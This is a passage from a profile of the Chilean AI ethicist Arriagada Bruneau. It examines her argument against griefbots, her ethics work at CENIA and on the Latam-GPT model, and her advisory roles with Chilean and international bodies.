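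In *The Affective Scaffolding of Grief in the Digital Age*, Fabry and Alfano describe griefbots as affective scaffolds, meaning outside supports that shape a person's emotions, as a photo album can. Araya and Arriagada-Bruneau accept this description in *A pessimistic approach to griefbots* (2025) but think the support does harm. They rely on what they call the Freudian view, that a bereaved person recovers by gradually letting go. On the rival continuing bonds view, healthy grief can include a lasting but changed relationship with the dead.

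They restate the Freudian view in terms of the free-energy principle, a theory from neuroscience that the brain keeps a model of the world, predicts what will happen and revises the model when it is wrong. Model evidence, *p(o | m)*, is the probability that a model *m* gives to the observations *o* that a person makes. The higher the evidence, the lower the surprise, which is defined as *−ln p(o | m)*. The brain can't easily calculate this probability, so it reduces free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. Reducing free energy therefore lowers the upper limit on how surprising the observations can be.

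Araya and Arriagada-Bruneau argue that griefbots make a mourner's model of the world more rigid and lengthen the adjustment to a death. For example, if a widow's husband used to text her every evening, each silent evening after his death contradicts her old model, and she slowly learns to expect a life without him. A griefbot that answers her texts removes part of that contradiction. Araya and Arriagada-Bruneau conclude that there is something inherently wrong in the idea of a griefbot, because its function predisposes it to disrupt grief.

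The Freudian starting point is open to challenge. Millar and Lopez-Cantero (2022) report that psychologists widely accept the continuing bonds approach. Krueger and Osler (2022), in *Communing with the Dead Online*, argue that chatbots may help some people keep such bonds through "habits of intimacy". The free-energy principle doesn't settle this dispute, because it favours accurate models, and a person can have an accurate model and still feel attached. The widow may know that her husband is dead and that a program writes the texts. Her model then predicts both his absence and the messages, and continuing to feel close to him is consistent with the theory. Araya and Arriagada-Bruneau need evidence that real users become confused or stuck.

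The evidence so far is mixed. In *Remember You* (2026), a study of griefbot users, one person called the bot a crutch that gave support "for a moment", as if a dead grandmother were there. Others used it to deal with unfinished business, and one felt that the dead person was forgiving them. Users also set emotional limits on their relationship with the bots. These accounts suggest that griefbots don't harm everyone, but a bot may comfort people even while it prolongs their grief. People interviewed for *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (2026) hoped for comfort but worried about dependency and prolonged grief. Researchers could test the pessimistic prediction by following similar bereaved people, with and without griefbots, for several years.

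Even if the prediction proved right, it would not show that griefbots are inherently wrong. Morphine can cause addiction, but doctors are right to give it in controlled doses. A therapist might likewise use a griefbot for a few farewell conversations. *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'* (2022) claims more cautiously that these bots *can* damage users' well-being, which is compatible with careful use.

### Shared ideas and conflicts

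Two beliefs recur in most of these works: AI changes the people who live with it, and those people should have a say in how others design and use it. The griefbot paper is consistent with the first belief but hard to reconcile with the second, since it condemns the technology whatever its users want. It also fits badly with her decolonial article, where she criticises universal standards built on Western thought. A Freudian theory of healthy grief is an obvious example of such a standard. Many Mexican families set out food for their dead relatives each November, and they don't regard this as a failure to let go. She could reply that an altar, unlike a griefbot, doesn't answer. That difference is important, but its effect on a mourner may still depend on local custom.

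Her work on disability conflicts with the decolonial article. In the article she sympathises with critics who find the principle of autonomy too individualist, yet her disability project aims to promote it. Families and institutions have often made decisions for disabled people in the name of care, so weakening the principle could hurt the people she wants to protect. According to its title, the project also aims for a "relational" AI, which suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. For example, a woman with an intellectual disability can decide for herself where to live while a friend helps her understand the options.

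This solution would not cover every case. In 2024 Arriagada Bruneau wanted local frameworks to stay in line with shared principles, while in 2025 she put more weight on the region's right to create its own. The two aims conflict if a community's tradition lets parents make that decision for their adult daughter, and neither article settles which aim should take priority.

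## Work for CENIA, governments and the public

Arriagada Bruneau has had a chance to put some of these ideas into practice at CENIA, an independent non-profit corporation in Santiago. The centre grew out of Chile's 2021 national AI policy, according to *Collaboration Could Be the Latin American Model for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RedCLARA's interview with CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto. CENIA's annual report, *Memoria Año 2024* (2025), describes training courses, five lines of research, and AI systems that its staff build for companies and public bodies. Contracts and tenders brought in $644,000 in 2024, equal to about 27% of the centre's core funding.

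### Her position at the centre

In her CV of August 2024, Arriagada Bruneau dates her post at CENIA as *investigadora joven*, or young researcher, from December 2022. She also used that job title in *Desafíos éticos actuales a la luz de la revolución sociotecnológica*, the slides for a talk in May 2023. According to her thesis, she did some of her CENIA work earlier in 2022, and that August she joined a panel at a CENIA evening on whether LaMDA, a Google language model, was sentient.

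CENIA does not explain the grade "young researcher" in its 2024 report. It divides its researchers into principal researchers who lead the research lines, associate researchers, and researchers it employs full time. It lists Arriagada Bruneau as an associate in the human-centred AI line, which López and Mendoza lead. "Young researcher" is therefore probably a junior grade for academics whose main job is elsewhere, as hers is at UC.

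It is unclear whether Arriagada is still a young researcher at CENIA. Researchers can apply to change category after an annual review, and her CV of March 2026 no longer lists the grade. But the Instituto de Éticas Aplicadas still called her a young researcher in August 2026, perhaps because nobody had updated the page. She was still working with CENIA in February 2026, when she spoke to the press for one of its projects.

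### The ethics working group

One of her first tasks was in CENIA's ethics working group, which the centre's scientific committee had requested. *¿Cómo navegar el camino hacia la ética en IA?* (2023), by López Moncada, Davidoff and Arriagada Bruneau, describes a group with one representative from each of five research lines. Davidoff advised it as a sociologist, and the lawyers Catherine Muñoz and Evelyn López gave unpaid advice. The authors thank four members: Margarita Castro, Cristóbal Moenne, Cristóbal Rojas and Federico Fuentes. All four come from the technical lines, so the fifth seat presumably belonged to Claudia López or Arriagada Bruneau.

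The group first asked whether AI projects need more than the usual research ethics committee. Such committees protect the people in a study, but many of the harms from AI come after the study ends. For example, a committee might approve a program that sorts welfare applicants because the researchers store the data safely, and an agency might later use it to wrongly refuse people benefits. López Moncada and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of review complement each other. They borrowed three questions from Bernstein and colleagues to ask about every project: what the risks are, which principles would reduce them, and how the research design can put those principles into practice.

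CENIA's own staff were not well prepared for such questions. At the end of 2022 the group held seven individual interviews, one group interview and three focus groups with researchers, developers, administrators and students. Few had formal training in AI ethics, and what they had picked up informally depended on their interests and jobs. Some saw ethics mainly as a limit on their work. The authors wanted to present it instead as a way to ask better research questions.

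They also had too many principles to choose from, so they reviewed seven documents that collected or compared existing lists. They then wrote a draft for CENIA and discussed it at a workshop with most of the centre. The final version has three general principles: sustainability, human rights and human control of AI. Under professional responsibility, it adds transparency, privacy, fairness, accountability and security. Transparency is central because people who don't know how a system works can't contest its decisions or find out who is answerable for them.

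The authors didn't expect every project to deal with every principle. They proposed a guide in which a project's features determine which questions its team must answer. For example, a team that labels data answers different questions from a team that expects to put its system into use. This makes it harder for a team to skip an inconvenient principle. But the authors don't say who would check the answers, or whether anyone could stop a project that gave bad ones.

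CENIA began a trial of the guide in the second half of 2023, and the authors hoped to publish the results soon. The results do not seem to have appeared, although her institute still lists an ethics guide for CENIA's projects among her recent work.

### The APEC study

In 2023 Arriagada Bruneau also co-wrote the bias study for APEC, a group of 21 economies around the Pacific that includes Chile. She wrote it with S. Adasme, Davidoff, López and J. Pertuze for APEC's steering group on the digital economy. The study compares practices for detecting and avoiding harmful bias.

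The study lists its authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what, but Arriagada Bruneau reviewed literature for it. That review led to her criticism of the isolationist approach, so the study's clearest effect was on her own research. APEC works by voluntary agreement and can't require its members to follow the study's advice.

The same year, she helped write the ethics section of the first *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial*, CENIA's regional index of how prepared countries are for AI.

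### Latam-GPT

CENIA's best-known project is Latam-GPT, a large language model (a program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of writing). The centre wants to give Latin American developers an open model they can adapt to local needs, such as answering questions about a country's health system. Latam-GPT isn't meant to compete directly with ChatGPT, according to the news agency AP.

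The project's supporters say that Spanish makes up only about 4% of the data behind large AI models and Portuguese about 2%. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this matters. The researchers used Wikipedia, its linked database Wikidata and advice from social scientists to write questions about Latin American culture and society. The language models they tested performed better on the culture of Spain than on that of Latin America, and most did better on some Latin American countries than on others. The study is not fully independent of CENIA, since its co-author Valentin Barriere was an associate researcher there in 2024.

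Karmim and colleagues give a good reason to try building such a model, but their work doesn't settle whether Latam-GPT does better. Researchers could test this by giving the same questions to Latam-GPT and to Llama 3, the Meta model on which CENIA built it. If the regional data helped, Latam-GPT should get more answers right, especially about the countries on which Llama 3 is least accurate. AP reported no test scores at the launch.

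CENIA had promised the model for mid-2025, as Buenos Aires Times' *LatAmGPT* (2025) reported, but it launched on 10 February 2026, according to the newspaper's *Latam-GPT* (2026). Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, spoke at the ceremony. The Chilean outlet TVR reported that the model had more than 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that the project had 65 formal partnerships, 15 participating countries and over 100 contributors, many of them volunteers. AP counted only 30 institutions, which is close to the figure CENIA had given a year earlier and may be out of date. Argentina took part through the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba, according to El Cronista's *El proyecto que busca poner a América Latina en el mapa*.

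The main backers were Chile's science ministry, the development bank CAF, Amazon Web Services and the Data Observatory, a Chilean technology centre. AP put the funding from CENIA and CAF at $550,000. This is very little for a model of that size, and the figure probably leaves out the volunteers' time.

The team collected over eight terabytes of text. By October 2026 the training data was usually described as more than 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in Spanish and Portuguese, which is a little over one terabyte at roughly four bytes per token. Either the team discarded most of what it collected or the two figures measure different things. Developers normally remove duplicates and badly written text, but a filter for "bad" writing can also remove dialect and informal speech, so the choice of filter affects who is represented.

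Most recently, CENIA reached a two-year agreement with Microsoft. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (30 October 2026) reports that the first phase provides $250,000 in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to be used by February 2027. The model already ran on Azure. Microsoft and CENIA also plan case studies in education, health and public services. CENIA describes the model as open, but the agreement does not settle the licence terms for others to change or reuse it.

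### What the ethics group has made public

CENIA divided the work on Latam-GPT among four groups: data, pre-training (the first and longest stage of training), ethics, and alignment and evaluation. Arriagada Bruneau heads the ethics group, according to her institute and AP. The group doesn't seem to have published any rules on data, consent or representation, so there is little evidence of what it has decided.

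In her most specific public statement, made at the launch, she told AP that the model uses data from private sources, which CENIA obtained through partnerships across the region, and synthetic data for subjects with too little material. Synthetic data are artificial examples, often text written by another AI model. She said the aim was to "understand where the gaps are in other models, where they fail" and use that knowledge to improve representation.

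Partnerships are better than copying texts without asking, but an institution can give permission without the consent of the people in its records. The sources include court decisions from Buenos Aires and school textbooks from Colombia. A court can lawfully share a divorce judgment, for example, without the couple knowing that it will help train a language model. The team could remove their names, but a small town and an unusual dispute might still identify them.

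If existing models have little information about a rural community in Bolivia, the synthetic text they generate about it may repeat their mistakes, and Latam-GPT would then learn the errors it was supposed to correct. People from the community could check the text first, but Arriagada Bruneau did not say in her remarks to AP whether anyone does this.

Supporters make broader claims for the project. Semanario Local, a Chilean newspaper, reported that CENIA promotes an ethical framework that protects fundamental rights, respects privacy and guarantees responsible use. No developer can guarantee responsible use of an open model, because anyone can download and adapt it. The claims about rights and privacy may be true, but CENIA would need to publish the framework before outsiders could judge. CENIA could answer most of the questions by listing its sources with the permission for each, giving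 people a way to have their data removed, and publishing test results by country.

Her documented contribution is leading the group and speaking publicly for its work. She also gave a keynote lecture on the ethics of Latam-GPT at Uruguay's Universidad de la República in November 2025. It is unknown whether the team rejected any data on her advice.

### Criticism of the project

The most practical worries are funding and keeping researchers. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025), a commentary from before the launch, asks whether Latin American institutions will keep paying for a model that needs constant updates, and whether the region can keep its best researchers. CENIA's own figures support both concerns. Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026) report in *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial 2025* that the region produces 6.6% of the world's GDP but receives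 only 1.12% of AI investment, and that it is losing AI talent at an increasing rate.

Luis Chiruzzo, an engineering professor at the Universidad de la República, told AP that Latam-GPT would have difficulty competing with large technology companies' models, but called it a significant advance. Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's executive director, said that the region now has the technical capacity to develop such models, and that this matters for regulation because people can't regulate what they don't understand. Soto proposes that countries cooperate, since none in the region has enough computing power by itself. These are good reasons to build a model for learning and research, but not for a school or ministry to choose Latam-GPT over a better one. Brookings also doubts that users will switch.

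At the launch, Boric spoke of "technological and cultural sovereignty", but Latam-GPT relies on a base model from Meta and cloud services from Amazon and now Microsoft. An open model helps if sovereignty means being able to inspect and adapt it, even when its base is foreign, but Latam-GPT has not achieved independence from foreign suppliers. CENIA planned to train later versions on a supercomputer at the Universidad de Tarapacá in northern Chile, starting in the first half of 2026. That would reduce the dependence on foreign cloud companies, though not on Meta's design.

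The criticism closest to Arriagada Bruneau's work is about representation. Brookings warns that Indigenous peoples, migrants and other marginalised groups need to help check the model, and quotes CENIA's general manager as saying that representing the region's full diversity will probably take "at least a decade". The first version works mainly in Spanish and Portuguese, and CENIA plans to add Indigenous languages later. In her article on decolonising AI ethics, Arriagada Bruneau wanted communities to shape the principles from the start. Adding their languages to a finished model falls short of that, although a small team with little money had to limit its first version.

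Several Chilean municipalities were already testing Latam-GPT in late 2025 to reduce school dropout and improve health services. The ethics group's decisions could matter a great deal for these projects. A program that helps teachers write to absent pupils' families is fairly harmless, but one that scores children by their risk of leaving school could lead to the surveillance of poor families that Arriagada has criticised.

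### Advice to public bodies

Outside CENIA, she has mostly advised public bodies as one expert among many. From September to November 2023 she took part in a working group on AI legislation for the Chilean Senate's Comisión Desafíos del Futuro, a committee on science, technology and the country's future. The group discussed a possible framework law, and she worked on its panel on future trends, ethics and the effects of AI. In June 2025 she joined two more of the committee's panels, one on justice and one on security and AI, which were to help write a proposal for modernising the courts with digital technology.

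In July 2024, Arriagada Bruneau was among those consulted in Chile on UNESCO's draft recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. According to her CV, 24 experts appointed by UNESCO led the drafting. Her institute describes her as an expert consultant to UNESCO in developing the guidelines, which could suggest that she helped write them. That October, she also took part in a project with Chile's science ministry to define the skills that common AI jobs require.

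Since 2025 she has sat on the scientific committee of ReTINa, a Colombian network of universities, companies and public bodies led by the Universidad de los Andes. ReTINa is helping to carry out Colombia's national AI strategy by building two large models, one to help control deforestation in the Amazon and one to detect basic health needs in medium-sized cities. She is also ethics director of the Artificial Intelligence Global Education Network (AIGEN), a teaching network, and spoke on its panel about universities and AI in October 2025. From 2021 to 2023 she was Latin American lead for the World Ethical Data Foundation, where she worked to reduce bias in the image library Shutterstock.

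Some of this work is training. In January 2026 she taught staff of Chile's electoral service about the ethics of AI in elections, and in March she gave a session for officials from across the Americas in a course that CENIA ran for the Organization of American States. Her CV, the main source for these roles, describes what each body set out to do but doesn't identify any recommendation that a body adopted because of her.

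### Chile's AI bill

The Instituto de Éticas Aplicadas credits her with "contributing to the enactment of the country's first AI legislation". The evidence does not support the word "enactment". In 2023, López Moncada and colleagues described a bill on AI and robotics that the Chamber of Deputies was still discussing, and CENIA quoted from a newer bill in its March 2025 report. It is unconfirmed whether Congress has passed either bill since then. Her institute gives no date or number for the law, though it could easily supply both if the law were in force.

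She herself describes the Senate's working group more modestly, as a forum for discussion aimed at creating a framework law. She can fairly claim to have advised senators while Congress was considering how to regulate AI, but her effect on the text is unknown.

### Columns, interviews and an award

Arriagada Bruneau has often appeared in the Chilean media, including CNN Chile and Radio Pauta. Since 2020 she has also worked on FICICO, a Spanish-language podcast about the philosophy of science and technology. Her strongest public claim is in the title of a June 2022 column for *Diario Financiero*, "Algoritmos éticos, ilusión más que solución" ("Ethical algorithms, more an illusion than a solution"). The title fits her later doubts about programming ethics into a system, but editors often choose headlines, and this one doesn't show what she thinks of narrower technical tools, such as tests for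 bias.

In June 2024 the headline of a Radio Futuro interview quoted her as saying that large companies' political and economic interests were dominating AI development. The same month she told the magazine *Negocio y Construcción* that technologies are not neutral and that human interests and values shape them. Latam-GPT depends on three of those large companies, which shows how hard they are to avoid. Her criticism is consistent with that dependence, because a person can object to a firm's dominance and still use its products to build an alternative.

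Arriagada Bruneau's clearest press statements in 2026 were about Latam-GPT. She does not seem to have published a view on AI's regulation or risks that year. In January she lectured on whether AI's role in producing knowledge creates a new crisis for scientific integrity, but the lecture's title is a question and doesn't indicate her answer.

Her CV also lists a young leaders award for 2024 from the newspaper *El Mercurio* and the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. She writes that it recognised her work on inclusive AI and her efforts to spread AI ethics in the region. The CV is the only source for the award.
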